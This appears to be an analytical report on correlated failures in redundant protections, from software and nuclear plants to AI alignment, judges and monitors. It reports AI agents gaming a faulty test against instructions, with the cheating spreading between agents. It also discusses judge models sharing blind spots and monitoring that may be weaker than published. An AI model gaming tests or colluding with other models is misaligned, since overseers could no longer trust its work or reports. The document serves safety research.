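Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. They considered all the programs that teams might write from a specification and defined θ(x) as the share that fail on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. They treated two teams working separately as two random draws from this collection. On any particular input x, the two programs therefore fail independently, and the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x).

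In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next. The overall chance that both programs fail is the average of θ² across inputs, whereas the independence formula squares the average of θ. The two differ by the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose there are two equally common inputs, an easy one on which 1% of programs fail and a hard one on which 19% fail, so the average failure rate is 10%. The chance that two programs both fail is 0.01% on the easy input and 3.61% on the hard one, for an average of 1.81%. Squaring the average failure rate would give only 1%. Once the first program has failed, the input is very probably the hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 10% to 18.1%.

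In Eckhardt and Lee's model, failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. The beta-factor calculation for two alignment techniques is a special case of this model, with θ = 1 when the shared cause is present and θ = r otherwise. The model also covers conditions that make every technique more likely to fail without making failure certain.

Majority voting can increase the risk of failure. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the risk of failure was lowest with seven versions and rose slightly with more.

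### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, and the chance that both programs fail is

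P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the next table, the first program always comes from method A, which fails 1% of the time on the first input and 19% of the time on the second. The inputs are again equally common.

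| Method used for the second program | Fails on first input | Fails on second input | Average failure rate | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A again | 1% | 19% | 10% | 1.81% |
| Equally good on both inputs | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Opposite strengths | 19% | 1% | 10% | 0.19% |
| Opposite strengths, but weaker overall | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 0.63% |

The last method fails much more often than method A, but adding it leaves about a third as much risk as adding a second program from method A.

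Littlewood and Miller showed that such an advantage is possible in theory, but using different methods does not guarantee it. They also found an optimal way to divide methods among versions for some systems that need only one working version, but no comparably simple rule for two-out-of-three voting.

### The 2026 replication with AI coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They gave the original specification to 23 AI models running in five coding tools and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these versions never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently.

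Ron and colleagues traced the failures largely to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Most came from two conditions that involve the smallest circle enclosing three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary if the points form a long, flat triangle. Using a different programming language gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs of versions that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

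Majority voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, the mean number of failures was 130.99, compared with 387.44 for a single version. The majority was never wrong in 11,844 of the groups (68%), whereas 56% of individual versions never failed.

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. These shared failures account for about 157 of the average version's 387 failures. Majority voting among three versions reduced the 157 only to 131, because any two of the 18 can outvote a correct third version. The other 230 failures came mostly from the worst version, and voting removed nearly all of them because other versions rarely made the same mistakes.

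The counts from the two experiments also show what would happen if one working version were enough to prevent failure.

| Average failures per million inputs | 27 student programs (1986) | 48 AI-written programs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A single version fails | 702 | 387 |
| Two versions both fail | 13 | 57 |
| At least two out of three fail | 37 | 131 |
| All three fail | 1.1 | 20 |

When one of the student programs from 1986 failed, the chance that another randomly chosen one also failed was about 1.8%. For the AI-written programs from 2026, it was about 15%. Unlike the total number of coincident failures, this conditional probability reflects how many versions fail on the same input. The total counts an input on which 18 versions fail once, just like an input on which two fail. It could therefore give the impression that the AI-written programs were more independent, since coincident failures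 were about ten times as common as independence predicts in 1986 and only 3.7 times as common in 2026.

This comparison does not show that AI agents generally write more similar programs than students do. Both experiments used the same small task, a single mistake dominates the 2026 results, and the two teams generated their random inputs differently.

A broader experiment also found dependent failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs from 12 AI models for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, this fell to 27% for three programs and 24% for five. Varying the programming language helped less than varying the model, and varying the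 prompt made little difference. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them had the same underlying mistake.

### Lessons for research funding

Using several programs can be worthwhile even if their failures are not fully independent. In the 1986 data, voting among three programs removed about 95% of failures. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures much further, to about one per million inputs, so an engineer who relied on that figure would have been badly overconfident. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions. However, some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the individual programs.

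Whether extra versions are worth their cost depends on what else the money could buy. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as more thorough testing. In the 2026 experiment, more testing would probably have been the better investment. A version with the common circle mistake failed on at least 419 inputs in a million, so 10,000 more random tests would have had a 98% chance of exposing it. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the best pair of models produced fully correct results 97% of the time, while the better model in that pair did so 98% of the time alone. A funder who can identify a very strong technique, or cheaply remove a weakness that several techniques share, may have little reason to pay for another technique.

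A shared problem statement can also cause programs that use different methods to fail together. The 2026 evidence for this is mixed, since the circle mistake was mainly an error in geometry. Comparing angles is a clearer example of ambiguity, because the specification allowed two ways of doing it that are mathematically equivalent but give different answers after rounding. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect the shared specification of causing common mistakes, but reports no known published study that tests this.

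Neither version of the launch experiment could detect the most serious specification error, which is a specification that requires the wrong behavior. The reference program follows the same specification, so every program can pass every test and still do harm. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that write, defend and test software, and argues that people must keep authority over the specification.

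Alignment teams could make the same mistake if they all define success as producing outputs that human judges approve of. RLHF and debate train models in different ways, but both could succeed by that definition and still produce a harmful system if people approve of the wrong things. A funder could guard against this by supporting a team that defines the problem differently, for example as limiting the damage a system can do, regardless of what judges think of it. Checking whether the common definition is right would also help.

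Keeping teams apart can make it harder to catch mistakes in the requirements they share. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against using several software versions on its 777 aircraft because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch such mistakes. Alignment teams that work in isolation may likewise avoid copying one another's mistakes but take longer to notice that they are all solving the wrong problem.

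### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

Researchers in these experiments could check every result against a known right answer. Alignment researchers often have no such answer, and some of the outputs that worry them most are ones nobody can judge. Diversity is therefore harder to measure in alignment, but also more valuable, because testing cannot remove faults that testers fail to recognise. Where tests do exist, using them to improve several techniques may make the techniques more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, which testing makes more reliable but may also make less diverse.

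Voting requires a majority of versions to be right, whereas defence in depth needs only one safeguard to succeed. In the 2026 data, at least two out of three versions failed on an average of 131 inputs per million, but all three failed on only about 20. Results for voting may therefore understate the value of adding a distinct safeguard. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that is closer to defence in depth, since its signals turn red whenever two programs disagree. This works because stopping a train is usually safe, and it would work less well for an AI system whose users suffer when it stops.

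The largest difference is that nobody can sample rare catastrophes a million times. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests represented about 20 years of use. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system that must respond correctly to occasional emergencies would have to pass about 46,000 tests without a failure to give 99% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

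Alignment researchers can instead study milder failures, which are more common. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses flaws produced by a particular AI system by the rate at which it misses flaws planted independently. A ratio above one means the system and its checker tend to fail together, and a ratio below one means they complement each other.

Such a measurement holds only for the mix of cases in the test. In the earlier example, 1% of programs fail on the easy input and 19% on the hard one. Suppose hard inputs make up 5% of the tests but half of the cases in real use. If one program fails, the chance that a second also fails would be 10% in the tests but 18% in use. Tests with too few hard cases can therefore make a second protection look more valuable than it is.

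## Measurements of shared errors among AI models

Several alignment techniques, including RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, use one AI model to judge or train another. Developers also use models to monitor other models at work. If the supervising model shares a blind spot with the model it supervises, it will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. A blind spot common to most models would therefore weaken all these techniques at once, even if separate teams had developed them and used models from different companies.

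Researchers have tried to measure how far models' errors coincide. Most have used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

### Correcting agreement for chance

In the simplest sense, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate is a poor measure of dependence because accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two independent models that are each right half the time agree on only 50%.

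A measure called error consistency corrects for this. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the agreement expected by chance is

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If O is the agreement that researchers actually observe, the chance-corrected agreement is

k = (O − E) / (1 − E).

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a value of 1 means they are always right or wrong together. A negative value means each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

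| Accuracy of each model | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | k | Chance that one is wrong when the other is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 | 10% |
| 90% | 91% | 82% | 0.5 | 55% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.5 | 75% |

The models with 90% accuracy and independent errors agree more often than the models with 50% accuracy and strongly dependent errors. The last column gives the probability that one model is wrong when the other is wrong. If both models have error rate p, this probability is p + k(1 − p). Suppose a developer uses one model to check another, and each is wrong on 10% of questions. Both are wrong on 1% of questions when k is 0 and on 5.5% when k is 0.5.

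*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined error consistency in two ways. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, while the refined measure counts only identical answers. The refined measure also uses the probability that a model gives to each option, so it treats a model that gives two options 49% and 51% as almost identical to one that gives them 51% and 49%, even though they choose different answers.

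### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

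The researchers also tested how similarity affects judging. Nine judge models marked written answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Preventing models from judging themselves is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

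Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation by training strong models on the answers of weaker supervisor models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong models improved most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from their supervisor's. On average, training raised their accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the supervisors scored only 79.2%. Some of the gain came from questions that the supervisor could answer but a strong model trained on correct answers could not. Weak supervisors will have less to teach strong models if the mistakes of the two become more similar.

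*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses two public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

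When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance in 97.5% of pairs on Helm and in every pair on Hugging Face. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between them.

Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often on their errors, but accuracy often mattered more. On Helm, pairs from one developer agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

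Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A developer also needs to know how often both are wrong. Suppose a model and its checker are both wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those. Comparing their answers would then miss an error on 6% of all questions. If both were wrong on only 5% of questions and still chose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the comparison would miss an error on 3%.

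The best model from each developer also served as a judge, treating its own answers as correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. Training a stronger model on such verdicts could push it towards the judge's mistakes, which is a concern for techniques meant to supervise models more capable than their supervisors.

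### Blind spots or hard questions

AI models might fail together simply because some questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee showed can happen with independently written programs. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines whether the same applies to AI models, using "monoculture" to mean that models agree more than they should.

A reanalysis of the two leaderboards used a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question. Allowing for difficulty removed much of the apparent dependence, and for some pairs of models a strong positive correlation became slightly negative. The 2025 findings therefore depend heavily on what researchers mean by independence. Goel and colleagues had found that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

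The correction can also hide real dependence. Researchers have to estimate how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot common to all the models looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues showed this with simple models that predict people's incomes. Forty of the models were of the same type and should have made similar mistakes, but when analysed alone, their errors seemed almost unrelated. The dependence appeared only when the researchers added other types of model, which could answer some of the questions that were hard for the first type. Jo and colleagues could not tell how much of the agreement on Helm came from hard questions and how much from weaknesses the models shared.

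When two models that a developer relies on fail together, the damage is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects which research would help. If the models fail together because they were trained similarly, a model trained differently might catch the errors. If the cases are hard for any model, another model will add little, and it would be more useful to fund research on making the cases easier to judge or on a protection that doesn't need to judge them.

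In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

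By a standard formula, n forecasters whose errors all correlate at ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when someone averages their forecasts. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro reports.

These correlations are not corrected for chance, however, and exaggerate the dependence. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. If half of the questions turned out to be yes, and two forecasters picked probabilities at random and independently of each other, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would still correlate at about 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is more convincing evidence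 of a common weakness. The models are now old, and the study does not show whether newer ones have the same bias.

### Finding models that fail differently

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would make different mistakes. They asked 38 models to respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the responses of each pair of models in two ways.

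One comparison used a separate language model to measure similarity in meaning. The other used file compression, which saves space by storing repeated patterns only once. Two responses share many patterns if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Tieman and Markou adjusted this measure for how often each character appeared, so that it mainly reflected the order of the text.

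They then tested the models on ten benchmarks and measured how much more often each pair gave the same wrong answer than chance would predict. A score of 0 means the pair did so no more often than chance would predict.

| Comparison between models | Excess shared error, most similar pairs | Excess shared error, most different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.167 | 0.086 |
| Meaning | 0.141 | 0.139 |

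The pairs that differed most on the compression measure had about half as much excess shared error as the most similar pairs. Difference in meaning did not predict excess shared error by itself. Two models can therefore express different ideas in open-ended writing and still make the same mistakes elsewhere.

Question difficulty is less of a problem for this comparison than for the leaderboard studies. All the pairs answered the same questions, so difficulty alone would not easily explain why some pairs shared fewer errors than others. The pattern remained after Tieman and Markou allowed for the models' accuracy, but it was modest, with an average correlation of about −0.22 when they also allowed for meaning. It also depended on adjusting for character frequencies. Without that adjustment, more distant pairs shared slightly more errors. Nobody has shown that choosing models by this measure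 makes a system safer, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

These studies suggest that labels such as "another developer" are poor guides to whether models' errors are independent. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and better models may do so more often. A developer using a second model as a check should measure how often both models miss the same cases, using cases like those the check is meant to catch. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured stacked safety checks and found that adding a different kind of check increased coverage more than adding another model judge.

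Similar measurements could help funders judge whether two safety techniques are really distinct. Goel and colleagues suggest applying different techniques to models and then measuring how similar the resulting models are. They give the example of unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that the two had similar effects. A funder who supported both because their descriptions differed may have funded less varied research than expected.

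### From mistakes to misbehaviour

A mistake on a benchmark usually means that a model did not know the answer, whereas a misaligned model may know what its developers want and do something else. Two models with the same gaps in their knowledge could therefore differ in their willingness to deceive people. A judge that makes few of the same mistakes as another model could still share its tendency to cheat, or collude with it.

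Benchmark results therefore cannot show how likely two models are to misbehave on the same occasion. They are more informative about oversight that fails because the judge does not understand what it is judging, but they still leave out work that nobody can assess. Most of these studies also use multiple-choice questions and test each model in isolation.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied misbehaviour directly and found that contact between AI agents can make one agent's misbehaviour depend on another's. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

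When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Testing agents one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat together. If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat about 0.5% of the time. With no change in their training, both would cheat about 6.6% of the time if the second agent saw the first agent's cheat after the check had accepted it, and then cheated 94% of the time.

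A shared instruction had a similar effect on agents that had no contact with each other. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. A large system could give the same badly chosen instruction to every agent at once.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread because other agents could read the rejected work in the team's records. After seeing the cheats there, nearly all of them labelled as rejected, 59 of 172 agents cheated.

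Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat and no labels on any agent's work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But contact could also spread good behaviour. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. Keeping agents apart would stop both cheating and good behaviour from spreading between them.

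The evidence on new tasks is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh agents that took over with only written notes and 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Starting agents afresh may therefore remove much of the dependence.

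The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. This suggests that a mix of models might contain the spread better than many copies of one model. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models in a different setting, so a model's resistance in one setting may not carry over to another.

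Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread between agents, but not how often it does in ordinary use. The agents also all did the same job, so the results do not show whether a monitor would start to tolerate misbehaviour after seeing enough of it.

### AI systems that do alignment research

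AI models could also become a shared cause of failure by doing the research. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely by itself. The estimate covers about 15,000 tasks, and Claude itself rated how much AI had contributed to them. Given what Goel and colleagues found about judges, it would be useful to know whether people or other models would give the same ratings.

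OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes the research tasks that its staff give to AI agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not comparable because the companies measured different things, and neither company gives a separate figure for alignment research.

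Models may also come to influence which directions researchers pursue. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Cheap AI labour could make neglected alignment techniques much easier to explore. A funder who could once afford a single unusual project might be able to afford 20. But if the same model works on all of them, a flaw in its understanding could affect every project. Nobody has measured the size of either effect for alignment research, so what follows is inferred from studies of other tasks.

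Some evidence suggests that many copies of a model are worth much less than the same number of independent researchers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent. Research involves more than forecasting, and Wen and colleagues got more variety from copies of one model by giving them different starting points. However, this may not help if the copies all misjudge the results in the same way.

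A simple example shows why exploration that takes few resources can still be worthwhile. Suppose each AI-led project has a 10% chance overall of producing a working technique, and one success is enough. There is a 50% chance that a blind spot in the AI model makes every project fail. Otherwise, each project independently has a 20% chance of success.

| AI-led projects | Chance of a success if all were independent | Chance of a success with the common blind spot |
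|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

Even with the blind spot, the chance that at least one of five projects succeeds is more than three times the chance for a single project. But however many AI-led projects there are, the chance cannot exceed 50%. With 20 under way, another AI-led project would add about 0.1 percentage points. A project led by people without the blind spot, with an independent 10% chance of success, would add about 5 points. On these assumptions, it would be a better use of money even if it cost 40 times as much as the AI-led project.

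People may share some of the models' blind spots, however, since models learn from what people write. Spiro found that before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters and AI models tended to be overoptimistic about the same topics. On technology questions, both overestimated the probability of a "yes" outcome by about 25 percentage points. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but a funder should not assume that a human team will notice what a model misses.

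Blind spots could do more damage when AI systems also test the techniques they develop. A failed project in the example produces nothing, but a real one might produce a technique that seems to work because the agents testing it have the same misunderstanding as those that designed it. If this happened in several projects, developers could end up with techniques that work in different ways but all fail under a condition no agent thought to test, much as 18 of the AI-written launch programs failed because of a single mistake in geometry.

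A funder could reduce this risk by using AI agents to explore many directions and reserving some of the money saved for tests that do not depend on the same model's judgement. For example, people could plant known faults in a model and check whether each technique deals with them. These people should work separately from the agents developing the techniques and include faults that those agents failed to predict.

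## What the records of nuclear plants and AI developers show about joint failure

Researchers can test whether protections fail together by planting faults in a model, or they can watch working systems for many years and count the joint failures. US nuclear plants have data of the second kind going back to 1980.

### How regulators count common-cause failures

A nuclear plant has several copies of its most important equipment, such as the diesel generators that start when the plant loses power from the grid. Engineers call each complete set a train, and one working train is often enough to keep the reactor safe.

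Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts search plants' equipment failure reports for events that meet four criteria, which Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) set out in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. First, at least two components in the same system at one plant must fail or deteriorate. Second, they must do so close enough in time to make it doubtful that the system could perform its task. Third, the failures must have a single shared cause to which the rest of the group is also exposed. Fourth, they must not result from a breakdown of equipment outside the components themselves.

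Many events are ambiguous. Two pumps may be worn but still running, or may fail weeks apart. Analysts therefore score how badly each component deteriorated, how close together the failures were and how strongly the evidence points to a shared cause. An event that affected three components might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure. The database contains 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020. The whole group failed completely in only 69 of them, and the other five-sixths were partial failures.

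The analysts then calculate alpha factors. If n₁ is the number of events in which one component failed, n₂ the number in which two failed, and so on up to the group size m, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

α₂ is the share of failure events in which exactly two components failed. Unlike the single fraction in the beta-factor model, alpha factors distinguish a double failure from the failure of a whole group.

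From 2006 to 2020, the database has about 153 events in which one emergency generator failed to start and one event in which two did. That single joint failure dates from 2009, and analysts attributed it to an inadequate procedure. It would put α₂ at 0.65% for a pair of generators. Because one event is weak evidence, the analysts combine it with experience from other equipment, which carries the weight of about 23 extra failure events, 0.47 of them joint. The result is

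α₂ = (1 + 0.47) / (153.4 + 1 + 22.4 + 0.47) ≈ 0.83%.

### What the figures mean for a backup system

To calculate a joint failure probability, we also need the chance that one generator fails. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, uses 0.222% as a representative chance that a generator fails to start. Plants test their generators one at a time, and in that case α₂ is roughly the chance that a shared cause has also disabled the second generator when the first fails. If Q is the chance that one generator fails,

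P(both fail) = α₂Q + ((1 − α₂)Q)².

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table applies this formula, and the matching one for three trains, to generators and motor-driven pumps. The 0.1% failure rate for a single pump is assumed for illustration, but the alpha factors for both types of equipment are official.

| Backup system in which one train is enough | All fail, if failures were independent | All fail, with shared causes |
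|---|---|---|
| Two generators | 4.9 per million | 23 per million |
| Three generators | 0.01 per million | 6 per million |
| Two pumps | 1 per million | 12 per million |
| Three pumps | 0.001 per million | 5 per million |

Fewer than 1% of generator failures are joint failures, but they account for about four-fifths of the risk that every generator fails when there are two, and nearly all of it when there are three. Adding a third generator cuts this risk by a factor of about 4, compared with 450 if failures were independent.

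These figures show how unreliable a different kind of backup could be and still be worth having. Suppose its failures were independent of the diesel generators' failures. As a second train, it would match another diesel generator even if it failed 1% of the time, nearly five times as often as a generator does. As a third train, it could fail about a quarter of the time, more than 100 times as often as a generator, and still match one. A real alternative would have to fail less often than this, because it would probably share something with the generators, such as a building or a maintenance crew.

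The estimates are uncertain even after decades of counting. Ma and Kvarfordt's 90% interval for α₂ runs from 0.09% to 2.2%, which puts the risk for two generators between 7 and 53 per million. Assuming independence would be a fair approximation at the low end but would understate the risk by a factor of about ten at the high end. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that combining the generator data with experience from generators alone, instead of from all equipment, lowers the alpha factors by 10–70%. They recommend using these lower figures, which would put the risk between 10 and 21 per million. The risk also depends on the test schedule. Under Degonish's formula for equipment that plants test all at once, the same alpha factor implies nearly twice as many failures from shared causes.

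The analysts also recorded which defence could have prevented each event. Better maintenance ranked first, and greater diversity of equipment or procedures ranked fourth. For complete failures, diversity ranked third, behind maintenance and monitoring. The ranking does not include costs, but it suggests that using different equipment is often not the most obvious remedy for a shared weakness.

The number of common-cause events fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that having so few failures will make the parameters harder to estimate and may require new methods.

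### Fukushima Daiichi

The cause of a failure also affects how likely it is to be joint. Across all causes, about 1.1% of failures to start in US pumps are joint, but Ma and colleagues put the figure at 3.5% for environmental causes. The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant is an extreme example of joint failure from an environmental cause.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. Three of its six reactors were running. They shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. Twelve of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators started as intended, and the other was out of service for maintenance. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, whose defences were designed for about 6 metres. Water flooded the basements of the turbine buildings at Units 1 to 4, which held most of those units' generators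 and much of the switchgear that distributed their power. It also disabled the batteries at Units 1, 2 and 4, and the seawater pumps that cooled many of the generators.

Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. It stood in a separate building on higher ground, and its switchgear stayed dry. It was cooled by air, so it did not need the seawater pumps. Unit 6's other two generators depended on seawater cooling and stopped. Operators used the surviving generator for Units 5 and 6 and brought both to a safe shutdown, which was easier because neither reactor had been running when the earthquake struck.

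Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator too. The flood did not reach those generators, but it did reach their switchgear, so they could not deliver power. An alignment technique could fail in the same way. A monitor might detect dangerous behaviour that every other safeguard missed, but still prevent nothing if its warnings went to reviewers who could not understand them. A funder assessing a distinct technique therefore has to consider everything the technique depends on.

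Other equipment gave the operators time. Unit 3's batteries survived, and pumps driven by reactor steam cooled Unit 3 for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for nearly three days. But workers could not restore cooling soon enough, and the fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3.

Another air-cooled generator on high ground, with its own switchgear, might have helped, but another diesel generator in a flooded basement would not have, however reliable it was. A higher sea wall might also have helped, because it would have dealt with the shared cause. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but by 2011 it had not built defences against one that high. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre but stood about 14 metres above the sea. A tsunami of about 13 metres did far less damage there, and all three reactors shut down safely.

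The alpha factors in the US database would not have predicted an accident like Fukushima. Analysts count events one reactor unit at a time, but the tsunami disabled several kinds of equipment at several units. According to an NRC document, the component groups in its models usually stay within one system because data are limited, although some include generators at neighbouring units. Idaho National Laboratory plans to study failures across units. Risk analysts usually model floods and earthquakes separately, using evidence about the hazard itself. Counting past events works best for fairly common shared causes, but for rare and severe ones engineers have to examine what each protection depends on.

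### The protections around deployed AI models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It first claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped the company's tests, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

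METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

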